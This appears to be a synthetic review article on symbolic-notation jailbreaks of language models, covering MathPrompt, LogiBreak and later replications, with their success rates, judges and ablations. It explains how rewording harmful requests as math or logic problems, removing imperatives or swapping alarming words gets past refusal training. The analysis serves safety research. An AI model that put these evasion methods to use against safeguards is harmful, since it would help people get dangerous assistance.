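# Formal notation and symbolic prompts as a test of language model refusals

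## How models learn to refuse, and what counts as a symbolic prompt

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chat assistant is such a model trained further to answer people. Developers also train assistants to decline some requests, such as those for help building weapons or breaking into computers. Most published examples for that training are ordinary sentences, usually in English. Models can also read other forms, including logic, set theory, program code and simple ciphers, so a user can write a request in a form that the published examples rarely contain. Researchers have used formal notation (symbols with fixed rules of use, such as those of set theory, logic or algebra) to test whether refusals depend on the content of a request or its wording. To interpret those tests, readers need to know something about where refusals come from, because more than one part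 of a chat product can produce them.

### From predicting text to refusing requests

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model receives the start of a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token a little more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and whatever notations the text contains.

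Most companies don't disclose what they train their models on, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of a 5.93-trillion-token corpus: 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic documents, 6.89% program code, 2.56% web pages about mathematics and 0.86% research papers in LaTeX, the markup language in which mathematicians typeset formulas. The last three total about 610 billion tokens. The institute's general web filter discards pages with too many symbols or too few letters, so the team deliberately added much of the mathematics from a separate collection that preserves the notation, and repeated that collection until its 34 billion tokens became 152 billion.

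A model that has only been pre-trained may continue a question with another question instead of answering it. Developers correct this with instruction tuning. They collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

Refusal training is the part of training after pre-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Its first step uses the same procedure as instruction tuning, with harmful requests and paired refusals mixed in among the ordinary examples, so developers can do both in a single run on one dataset. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier experiments, a mix with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The Olmo recipe is close to that proportion. About 86,000 of the 2.25 million supervised examples for its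 larger reasoning model, or just under 4%, come from safety datasets, compared with about ten times as many mathematics examples.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the quantity that this kind of training minimizes:

L = α · Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(harmless request, answer)

Here ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, which decreases as the model assigns the desired response a higher probability, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more emphasis on refusing and may make the model somewhat less useful.

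Refusal training can make a model refuse many more harmless requests. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave plain refusal training to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Its refusal rate on reworded harmful requests rose from 22.1% to 36.0%, while its refusal rate on difficult but harmless requests rose from 25.7% to 78.9%. A common remedy for weak refusals is to add harmful requests in altered forms, such as role-play or translation, to the training data. But if only the harmful requests appear in those forms, the model may learn to refuse anything in those forms. When Wu and colleagues put harmful and harmless requests through the same seven kinds of rewriting and rewarded consistent decisions across them, refusals of harmful requests reached 46.7% and refusals of harmless ones fell to 17.4%. The evidence covers only small models and one family of methods,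 but it is consistent with models learning to refuse based on whatever feature best separated the harmful from the harmless examples in training.

The second step replaces imitation with comparison. People, or another model, rank several responses to the same request, and training makes the preferred response more probable. On a harmful request, the preferred response is usually a refusal. *RISA* (2026) recounts how this idea, which predates chat assistants, developed. Researchers first devised a general method of reinforcement learning that learns a reward function from people's choices between pairs, and then applied it to language generation. The developers of OpenAI's InstructGPT later combined it with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, fitting a reward model to ranked outputs and using it for reinforcement learning. A later method, direct preference optimization, learns from the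 ranked pairs without a separate reward model. In the reinforcement version, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Unlike imitation, this gives the model practice on its own output, but the requests still come from a finite collection that somebody assembled.

Developers have also changed their minds about the right response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train its models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. The paper shows the weakness of this approach with two English prompts that ask for the same pyrotechnic data. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that stated its purpose bluntly. Neither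 prompt used symbols, so sensitivity to wording is not limited to formal notation.

To train GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe response scores zero however helpful it is, while general guidance without dangerous detail can score well. In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the model trained with the newer method gave safer responses to requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and did about as well as the other on openly malicious requests. The newer method complicates any experiment that counts refusals, since a perfectly safe response may no longer contain one.

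### Safety filters around the model

A safety filter, also called a guard model, is a separate classifier, with its own training data, that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, call such filters system-level defences, as opposed to model-level defences like refusal training, which change the model itself. Most guard models learn to sort inputs into a fixed list of broad categories, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out, but a category such as cyber abuse contains both attacks and the legitimate study of attacks.

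Large developers combine these defences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of misuse. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. OpenAI tests resistance to them without the production classifiers, so its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents the results as a measure of only one layer of defence.

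One layer can fail while another works. Suppose a harmful request arrives in a cipher, and the input filter lets it through because it cannot decipher it. The model may still decipher the request, recognize the content and refuse. If the model instead complies in plain English, an output filter may catch the answer. The harmful answer reaches the user only if every layer fails. These failures may still be correlated, because a form that is unfamiliar to the model's refusal training may well be unfamiliar to the filter too. Mazeika and colleagues also note that an output filter can miss an answer that is itself in code.

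Filters also block some harmless requests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accepted this when it chose a wide safety margin for the classifiers around its Fable 5.1 model. When a filter blocks a request, neither a user nor a researcher can tell whether the model would have refused it. Tests through a commercial product may therefore measure the model and its filters together, whereas tests on a downloaded model with no filter measure refusal training alone.

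### Familiar to one stage of training, unfamiliar to another

A model's training distribution is the range of inputs its training examples are drawn from and how often each kind occurs. An input lies outside this distribution when similar examples are absent or very rare, and the model must then extrapolate from different ones. Each stage of training has its own distribution, so LaTeX proofs, which are common in pre-training data, may be unlike anything in the refusal data.

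Much of the mismatch arises because refusal data takes more deliberate work to produce than pre-training text. Developers scrape pre-training text from the web, so it includes homework, source code and forum posts in many writing systems whether or not anybody planned for them. In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a preference dataset cannot feasibly cover everything in the pre-training text. The breadth of that text varies from model to model. The Olmo team's corpus is rich in formulas and code, but it has much less text in foreign scripts than a multilingual model's corpus because the team kept only English documents from the web.

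*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) gives the best picture of the published safety data. It reviews 144 open datasets published by December 2024. Of these, 113 were in English only, 88 consisted of chat-style questions and instructions, and 13 aimed specifically at jailbreaks. Most are for evaluating models, and only six consist of good example conversations made for training. The review deliberately excluded datasets for code-generation models, so it cannot show how well safety data covers code.

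Published data is also an imperfect guide to what companies use. Nearly half of Olmo's safety examples come from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests rewritten with tactics from real jailbreaks, so even openly published training data includes more than direct requests in plain English. OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers and does not publish the full set of prompts. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a commercial model's refusal training covered a particular notation. It is reasonable to guess that it did not cover most notations, but the guess is weaker for any notation already used in a well-known jailbreak.

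A model may or may not refuse a prompt that lies outside the training distribution. Refusal training generalizes somewhat beyond its examples, since otherwise 5% of a dataset could not have such a large effect. The hypothesis that abilities generalize further than refusals is called mismatched generalization.

### Five kinds of symbolic prompt

Here, an encoding is any rewriting of a request that changes its form but is meant to keep its meaning. This literature contains five kinds of encoding, which a harmless sentence can illustrate.

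| Kind | What changes | "Every guest is greeted" |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted symbols or altered letters | Some characters within the words | 3very gu3st is gr33ted |
| Ciphers and Base64 | All the letters, by a reversible rule | fwfsz hvftu jt hsffufe |
| Another script or spelling | The writing system | эври гест из гритид |
| Code or structured data | The grammar | all(greeted(g) for g in guests) |
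| Reformulation as a mathematical problem | The task itself | Let G be the set of guests and W the set of people who are greeted. Show that G ⊆ W. |

The cipher in the second row moves each letter one place along the alphabet. Base64, also in that row, is a standard way of writing computer data with 64 printable characters. The third row spells the English sounds in Cyrillic letters.

The first three kinds are usually surface encodings, which follow a fixed rule and leave the original words in place or easy to restore. Code may or may not be one. A data file may contain the original sentence unchanged in one of its fields, while a program may rebuild the sentence from scratch.

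Reformulation is different because another model restates the request as a new problem, such as a proof. That model has to assign meanings to the sets and conditions, and it can lose part of the request or add to it. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) separates reformulation from rule-based formatting that only makes a text look mathematical. Both methods can produce prompts equally full of symbols.

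First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", shows how much of a symbolic prompt remains ordinary language. In it the sentence about the guests becomes

∀x (Guest(x) → Greeted(x))

In the formula ∀x (Guest(x) → Greeted(x)), ∀x means "for every x" and the arrow means "if … then", so the formula means that every guest is greeted. The logical signs are notation, but "Guest" and "Greeted" are English words. Replacing them with P and Q gives ∀x (P(x) → Q(x)), which could just as well mean "every whale is a mammal". The logical signs give only the sentence's structure, so anyone who wants a model to understand what a formula is about has to supply labels or a key, usually in English.

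Logic of this kind has no imperative either. A formula can only express that something is true, so the instruction has to come from elsewhere, typically from a template, the fixed text that researchers place around every encoded request.

A typical symbolic prompt is therefore a mixture of notation, English labels and English instructions. If a model refuses it less often than the plain request, the cause may be the notation, the template, or a reformulation that softened the request. If the model does refuse, it may have responded only to a single alarming label, not to the logic.

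### How experiments count success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge marks the response as harmful compliance. The judge is the rule, model or person that labels each response. Mazeika and colleagues write the rate for a harmful behaviour y as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are the prompts that try to elicit the behaviour, f(xᵢ) is the model's response to one of them, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. If 30 of 100 prompts succeed, the rate is 30%.

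Researchers in this area often use two public sets of requests. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and includes classifiers for judging models' responses. JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, so that researchers can see whether a model refuses a request because it is harmful or merely because of its topic.

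Nearly all the difficulty in using this formula comes from c. HarmBench counts a response as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote does not work, in order to measure willingness separately from skill. A judge that counted only usable help would give a lower rate for the same responses. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examines how such criteria differ from paper to paper, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates use rates that measure different things. Judges can also misclassify responses under any criteria.

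With symbolic prompts, the attack success rate and the refusal rate need not sum to 100%. A model can misread the notation, or solve the mathematics without addressing the request it encodes, and such a response is neither a refusal nor harmful help.

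## Experiments with requests written in set theory and logic

The claim that mathematical notation gets harmful requests past refusal training comes mainly from two studies. One mixed set theory with algebra and logic, and the other used only first-order logic. In both, models that refused nearly every plain request gave harmful answers to many of the same requests in symbolic form. Other groups have since rerun both experiments and found large effects on most models from 2024, smaller ones on GPT-5, and almost none on Claude Sonnet 4 in English.

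### MathPrompt

In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics*, Bethany, Nolazco Flores and colleagues (2024) began with 120 questions about harmful behaviour. About 80% came from public datasets, and human experts wrote the rest. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to restate each question as a mathematical problem, a procedure they named MathPrompt. The problems combined set theory, abstract algebra and symbolic logic, so the results can't isolate the effect of set notation alone. The researchers then gave each problem to a target model in a fixed template that asked for more than a mathematical solution.

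The target models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each question produced one answer per model. HarmBench's classifier counted an answer as a success only if it was clearly harmful and addressed the original question. The mathematical problems succeeded 73.6% of the time on average, compared with about 1% for the plain questions.

That average covers 13 configurations but only 11 models, because two Gemini models were tested with Google's adjustable safety settings both on and off. The lowest rate was 65.8% (79 of the 120 questions), for Claude 3 Opus and for Gemini 1.5 Flash on its default settings. The highest was 87.5% (105 questions), for Claude 3 Haiku. More capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-4o had a higher rate (85.0%) than the older GPT-4 Turbo (67.5%), though Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest of Anthropic's models. With 120 questions,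 a rate near 74% has a margin of error of about eight points, so much of the ordering in the middle could be chance.

The classifier made too few errors to explain the main result. The researchers labelled 100 random responses by hand and agreed with the classifier on 87. Even if the classifier had wrongly marked all the other 13 as harmful, the average would fall only to about 60%.

The models received the mathematical problems inside the template but the plain questions without it, and the main text includes no test of plain questions with it. The 73.6% therefore measures the combined effect of the notation, GPT-4o's rewording and the template, which weakens the comparison with plain questions.

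All the models tested date from 2023 or 2024, and developers have known about the method since September 2024. The rates show how far refusal training extended at that time and are not estimates for current products.

### LogiBreak and its three judges

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) included a control for the template in *Logic Jailbreak*. The study was first posted in May 2025, and the figures below come from a 2026 revision. Their method, LogiBreak, starts from the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. GPT-3.5 translated each request into first-order logic, and the researchers put a short contextual phrase before the formula and an instruction after it. They tested six models: the small open models Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

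Each model received each request five times. The single-attempt score counts only the first response. The five-attempt score counts a request as a success if at least one of the five responses succeeds. Three judges scored the responses. One was a rule that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The other two were language models, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, which assessed the content. The average success rates over the six models, in per cent, were as follows.

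| Judge | Plain, one attempt | Logic, one attempt | Plain, five attempts | Logic, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase rule | 9.7 | 70.0 | 17.0 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.5 | 63.7 | 2.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 41.8 | 3.6 | 64.0 |

The study's most robust result is the large gap between plain and logical requests, which all three judges found, though its size depends heavily on the judge. The phrase rule also counts nonsense and answers to the wrong question as successes, so its 70.0% is closer to a rate of non-refusal than of harmful help. The choice of judge also changes which model looks safest. On a single attempt, Llama 3 8B had the second-highest success rate under the phrase rule (79%) and the lowest under GPT-4 (29%), presumably because many of its responses contained no refusal but also little that GPT-4 considered harmful.

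The five-attempt scores show something else, which is that requests differ a lot in how easily they get through. If every request had the same chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the five-attempt score would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵

For GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 judged 41% of single attempts successful, so the formula predicts about 93% over five attempts. The measured rate was 63%, so some requests must succeed almost every time and others almost never. Success varies partly by topic. Peng and colleagues found that requests about fraud and privacy succeeded more than 80% of the time over five attempts on every model, while those for sexual content or expert advice stayed below 80%. However, JailbreakBench has only ten requests per topic, so one request changes a topic's rate by ten percentage points.

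Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated harmful requests unchanged. The success rate was 100% according to a check for refusal phrases, 50% when the model Qwen3 graded the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. A five-attempt score for an encoding therefore means little unless the plain requests also get five attempts. Peng and colleagues made this comparison, and under the phrase rule the success rate of plain requests against DeepSeek-R1 rose from 18% to 38% with five attempts.

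### Did the formulas keep the meaning?

Peng and colleagues checked whether the translation into logic had softened the requests. Bilingual volunteers first corrected the translations. Then, for each language, three doctoral candidates in logic or linguistics independently judged whether the formulas kept the original meaning. Their agreement was at least 0.90 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled disagreements by discussion with a senior logician.

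The other check was automatic. The researchers translated each formula back into ordinary language and compared the result with the original request using BERTScore. This measure represents each token as a vector that depends on its context, and matches it with the most similar token in the other text. Averaging the similarities over the back-translated text gives the precision P, averaging them over the original gives the recall R, and the final score combines the two:

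F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

English scored 0.946, Chinese 0.931, Japanese 0.919, Spanish 0.913 and Dutch 0.898.

These scores show that the formulas kept most of the vocabulary, which is unsurprising when the predicates are ordinary words. They are weaker evidence that the formulas kept the logic, because "Every guest is greeted" and "Some guest is greeted" would score as very similar despite their different meanings. The human review is better evidence of this, since logicians would notice a wrong quantifier. Neither check covers the template, which supplies the instruction.

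### What the ablation isolates

In an ablation to test how much the formula contributed, Peng and colleagues replaced it with the original plain English request and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They tested five of the models and scored five attempts. The success rate fell from 70–85% to 0–8% according to the Llama judge, and from 78–88% to 2–28% under the phrase rule. The lower rates were close to the same models' rates on the plain requests with no template.

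This rules out the simple explanation that the surrounding text makes models answer anything. The contextual phrase did help a little, since success fell by about eight points on average when the researchers kept the formula and dropped the phrase. They never dropped the closing instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how often a formula alone would produce a harmful answer. The instruction may have a large effect when combined with a formula and almost none with plain English.

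Peng and colleagues conclude that the logical reformulation drives the effect. That is fair if "reformulation" means every change made in translating the request from English to logic. Besides introducing symbols, the translation removed the imperative, broke the sentence into separate predicates, and replaced some of the wording with names that GPT-3.5 or the volunteers chose. The ablation did not test the symbols separately from these other changes. That would require writing out each formula in stilted English, with the same predicates in the same order, and putting it inside the same template.

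### Results in other languages

Peng and colleagues also translated the 100 requests into Chinese, Dutch, Japanese and Spanish and wrote formulas with predicates in those languages. The next table gives the average single-attempt success rate, in per cent, across six models for English and five for the other languages, which exclude DeepSeek-R1.

| Language | Refusal-phrase rule | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 |
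|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.0 | 63.7 | 41.8 |
| Chinese | 91.8 | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| Dutch | 95.6 | 84.8 | 88.8 |
| Japanese | 97.2 | 88.2 | 32.4 |
| Spanish | 93.4 | 91.6 | 68.8 |

In Chinese and Japanese, the small models gave less harmful help than the large ones. The Llama judge scored Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B at 48% each over five attempts in Chinese, compared with 75% to 81% for the other three models. Peng and colleagues looked at the responses and found that the small models often misunderstood the formulas. They didn't refuse, but their answers missed the point of the request. Failure to understand can therefore look like safety, and a model could become less safe in this respect as it gets better at reading logic.

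The evidence for this is weaker in Japanese. With GPT-4 as the judge, the two small models scored 37% and 39% over five attempts and the three larger ones scored 58% to 66%. With Llama as the judge, all five scored above 90%. The judges differ by more than 50 points on the same responses from the small models, so at least one must be badly wrong, and the study has no human labels to show which.

Peng and colleagues attribute the high rates in Dutch and Spanish to a shortage of safety training data in those languages. But they give no rates for plain requests in either language, so the high rates could be partly due to weaker refusals there, whether or not a request is written in logic.

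### Later tests of first-order logic

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) made that missing comparison in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* They applied LogiBreak to 200 requests from HarmBench and 520 from AdvBench, an older public set, in ten languages. For languages other than English, they kept the English formula and translated only the predicate names. Each model gave one response at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and GPT-4o labelled it safe, unsafe or invalid. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses on HarmBench in English and in Telugu, an Indian language with much less training text.

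| Model | English, plain | English, logic | Telugu, plain | Telugu, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 61.0 | 4.0 | 54.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.5 | 80.0 | 47.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.0 | 59.5 | 35.5 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 74.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 66.5 | 49.5 | 27.0 |

For five of the six models, the English results confirm LogiBreak's findings with different requests and a different judge. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, usually explained why the action in the formula was dangerous, and sometimes treated the formula as an exercise in semantics and explained how to read it. So a model can understand this notation and still decline. Claude Sonnet 4 was less robust in Spanish, where its unsafe rate rose from 4.0% to 19.0%, and in Swahili, where it rose from 6.0% to 29.5%.

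In Telugu, all four open models answered a third to a half of plain harmful requests, and fewer when those requests were written as logical formulas. Atil and colleagues suggest that models interpret unusual forms better in languages with plenty of training text, where their refusals of plain requests are also strongest. This fits the confusion that Peng and colleagues saw in small models reading Chinese. The two studies disagree about Spanish. LogiBreak was more successful in Spanish than in English according to all three of its judges, whereas Atil and colleagues found lower rates in Spanish for five of their six models on HarmBench. The studies used different datasets and translation procedures, so there is no obvious way to tell which is right, but the disagreement counts against any simple ranking of languages.

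In perhaps their most useful test, they replaced the predicate names with synonyms and left the logical structure unchanged. If structure alone explained the effect, this should have made no difference. On the English HarmBench requests, the unsafe rate shifted by 31 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 15.5 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the smaller shifts may be due to chance, but a 31-point shift over 200 requests is not. The ordinary words inside a formula evidently matter. The logical symbols had no consistent effect. Formulas with a negation succeeded more often on HarmBench and less often on AdvBench.

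### Later tests of set theory

*Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* compares several encodings and reruns the set-theory method on newer models, using GPT-4.1 mini to write the problems. GPT-4o mini is the one model tested in both studies. The method succeeded against it on 77.5% of the original 120 questions, and in the rerun on 60.4% of 159 HarmBench requests and 70.0% of JailbreakBench requests. The method evidently also worked for other researchers, at somewhat lower rates.

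GPT-5 was much more resistant, with attack success rates of 27.7% on HarmBench and 52.0% on JailbreakBench, compared with 2.5% and 5.0% for plain requests. An input filter that blocks some biology requests before they reach GPT-5 may explain part of the improvement. GPT-5 mini had similar rates of 24.5% and 44.0%. Gemini 3 Flash was no better than the models of 2024, at 67.3% and 69.0%. One automated judge, GPT-5 nano, labeled all the responses, and no human checked its labels. The results also depend heavily on the choice of requests, as the difference between GPT-5's two rates shows. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash both came out in 2025, so these results don't support a firm estimate for the leading models of late 2026.

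### How well published rates hold up in general

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks from their papers and, where available, their code. Neither MathPrompt nor LogiBreak was among them. With the original model and dataset, and the original judge where practical, the rebuilt versions had success rates that differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, with about as many higher as lower. The procedure slightly favoured agreement, because the agents got an extra round of repairs only when their version fell more than ten points short. Still, the results suggest that the success rates researchers publish for their own jailbreaks are mostly accurate under the conditions in which they measured them.

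Those conditions strongly affect the results. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 methods on the same ten models with the same judge. The method most similar to the mathematical encodings, which combines equations with program code, succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company. Methods that put requests into code or other structured formats averaged a 65.2% success rate on GPT-5.1. An average such as MathPrompt's 73.6% therefore depends on which models the researchers included.

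In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured a far smaller effect. They applied eleven known jailbreaks to eight open models and calibrated their automated judges against human labels. The attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, though three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, keeps its list of attacks secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any were mathematical. The result is a reason to be cautious about high published rates in general, but it is not a failed replication of either study.

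### Category theory

Bethany and colleagues wrote that they had not tried topology or category theory. No controlled test of category theory seems to have appeared since, so any claim that it works better or worse than set theory is a guess.

A category consists of objects, arrows between them and a rule for composing the arrows. The objects can be the subsets of a collection of people, with an arrow from one subset to another whenever the first lies inside the second. The earlier example G ⊆ W, for "every guest is greeted", then becomes G → W. An experiment that changed only this sign would probably find very little. If researchers instead asked a helper model for a whole new problem in the style of category theory, the wording, length and difficulty would change too, and the researchers couldn't attribute the result to category theory unless they held those fixed.

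Requests written in category theory might succeed more or less often than requests in set theory. Category theory is probably rarer than set notation in refusal data, which might make refusals less likely, but it is also rarer in pre-training text, which might make misunderstandings more likely. The nearest evidence suggests that these requests would succeed less often. In *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, requests in quantum mechanics notation, another specialized formalism, succeeded less often than requests in set theory on all eight models.

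## Experiments that separate notation from reformulation

In both MathPrompt and LogiBreak, a language model rewrote each harmful request, so the symbols always came with new wording and a new structure. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, posted in May 2026, is the most direct attempt to separate the effect of notation from that of rewriting. The researchers compared three reformulations by a helper model with three surface encodings, which keep the original words. The reformulations succeeded about half the time, while the surface encodings succeeded little more often than plain requests. The researchers conclude that the rewriting causes the effect, not the notation. Their results are good evidence that symbols alone do little, but they don't show which part of the rewriting matters.

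### Six encodings and eight models

The helper model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote three versions of every request. The set-theory version closely follows MathPrompt. The formal-logic version, which was new, states premises in first-order logic and asks for a proof. The quantum-mechanics version describes a situation as the state of a physical system and asks how to bring about another state.

The three surface encodings were produced without a model. One splits the request into a few consecutive pieces and writes them as the terms of a sum. Another writes the same pieces as events in a conditional probability. The third scatters mathematical symbols between the words, so that "Every guest is greeted" might become "Every ∇ guest is ∑ greeted".

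The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench and all 100 from JailbreakBench, and each model answered each prompt once. The judge, GPT-5 nano, labelled each answer a jailbreak or a refusal and had no label for answers that misunderstood the problem. The table gives the attack success rates on HarmBench, in per cent. The researchers ran the surface encodings on only the first four models.

| Model | Plain | Set theory | Logic | Quantum | Sum | Scattered symbols | Probability |
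|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6 | 60.4 | 58.5 | 50.3 | 30.2 | 20.8 | 17.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 56.6 | 57.2 | 50.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.4 | 65.4 | 61.6 | 49.7 | 14.5 | 10.1 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.4 | 59.1 | 60.4 | 44.7 | 15.7 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.0 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 21.4 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.9 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 14.5 | – | – | – |
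| GPT-5 | 2.5 | 27.7 | 32.1 | 13.2 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | 67.3 | 58.5 | 59.1 | – | – | – |

### The comparison on matched models

The researchers report HarmBench averages of 46.3% for reformulations, 11.0% for surface encodings and 10.0% for plain requests. These averages cover different models. The figures for reformulations and plain requests include all eight, while the figure for surface encodings leaves out both GPT-5 models, which resisted the reformulations best. Restricting everything to the four models that received all the encodings gives a fairer comparison:

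| Average over the same four models | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 8.0% | 5.8% |
| Surface encodings | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| Reformulations | 56.2% | 64.2% |

On HarmBench, the gap between reformulations and surface encodings widens from 35 points to 45 when they are compared on the same models. On each of the four models, the weakest reformulation beat the strongest surface encoding by at least 20 points on both sets of requests. Neither chance nor a moderately unreliable judge could plausibly produce that pattern.

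The researchers also gave these four models every prompt twice in a row to test whether a trivial change of layout made the encodings stronger or weaker. The repetition had little effect on average. Over 56 comparisons, the mean change in success rate was −0.46 points, and 48 of the changes were within five points.

### Why symbols alone do little

This is likely because scattering symbols through a sentence leaves all its words in their original order, so a model that can parse the sentence despite the symbols still receives the same request that its refusal training covered.

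The small average effect of surface encodings hides a difference between models. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all three encodings lowered the success rate, from 10.7% to between 0% and 3.1%, perhaps because the model treats an obvious disguise as a warning sign. On the other three models, surface encodings roughly doubled the average success rate, from about 7% for plain requests to 14% on HarmBench and from about 6% to 12% on JailbreakBench.

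GPT-4o mini accounts for much of the rise. Its rate was 30.2% when the request appeared as a sum and 12.6% when the request was plain, a difference too large to be chance. But notation is a poor explanation even for this model, because the probability version contains the same pieces of text in more elaborate notation and did no better than the sum on any of the four models. On GPT-4o mini it reached only 17.6%. Splitting the sentence and having the model reassemble it may matter more than the mathematical signs.

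GPT-4o mini may also be unusually sensitive to changes of form. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models 370 harmful requests in their original English and in four other forms, none of them mathematical. After correction for the number of tests, harmful help increased significantly only for GPT-4o mini with the Chinese requests, from 7.6% to 13.5%.

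### What else the rewriting changed

In their conclusion, the researchers name "reformulation depth" as the decisive factor. Elsewhere in the paper, they note that the two families of encoding also differ in length, complexity and formatting, so the results can't be attributed to depth alone. The more cautious reading is right, and the families also differ in ways the researchers don't list.

The reformulated prompts and the surface encodings also used different templates. The template for reformulations asked the target model for more than a solution to the problem, an instruction the researchers call critical. The template for surface encodings said that the prompt contained a message to decode, which may have made the model more likely to refuse. The researchers didn't test either kind of encoding with the other's template, or a plain request in the template for reformulations. Peng and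 colleagues found that LogiBreak's template had little effect on a plain request, but its wording differs from that of the template for reformulations, so the finding may not apply here.

Surface encoding and reformulation also differ in how reliably they preserve a request's meaning. A surface encoding keeps the request intact by construction, whereas the helper model could soften it, add detail or drop part of it. Logicians checked for such changes in LogiBreak, but nobody compared the reformulated problems with the originals. If the helper made some requests milder, a model that answered them was partly responding to a different question.

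It is also unclear what makes a reformulation deep. The researchers argue that nobody can recover the intent of a deeply reformulated prompt without solving the problem, and they propose a defence that first decodes such prompts into ordinary language. But in the sample problems they print, English definitions beside the symbols state the subject fairly plainly. Quantum problems averaged 38.0% over the eight models on HarmBench, compared with 50.7% for set theory and 50.1% for logic. The researchers suggest that the quantum problems scored lower because they kept telltale English words as labels for their states, which is a difference in vocabulary rather than depth. If so, the choice of vocabulary matters a good deal, which fits the earlier results from swapping LogiBreak's predicate names for synonyms.

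LogiBreak counts against the idea that only a deep reformulation works. Its formulas stay close to the original sentence and pose no new problem, yet they succeeded against most of the models they were tried on. Perhaps the main effect comes from removing the imperative or a few alarming words, which both a translation into logic and a full reformulation can do.

### Rewriting without symbols

If rewriting is what matters, it should also work in ordinary language. Two studies bear on this, and they point in different directions.

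*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety filters by the same research group, tested semantic camouflage, an existing method that disguises a request without mathematical symbols. The tests used text-only prompts on three small open models that can also read images. The table compares success rates with no effective defence in place.

| Model | Plain | Camouflage, no symbols | Formal logic |
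|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 5% | 28% | 39% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3% | 47% | not reported |
| Pixtral 12B | 45% | 42% | 51% |

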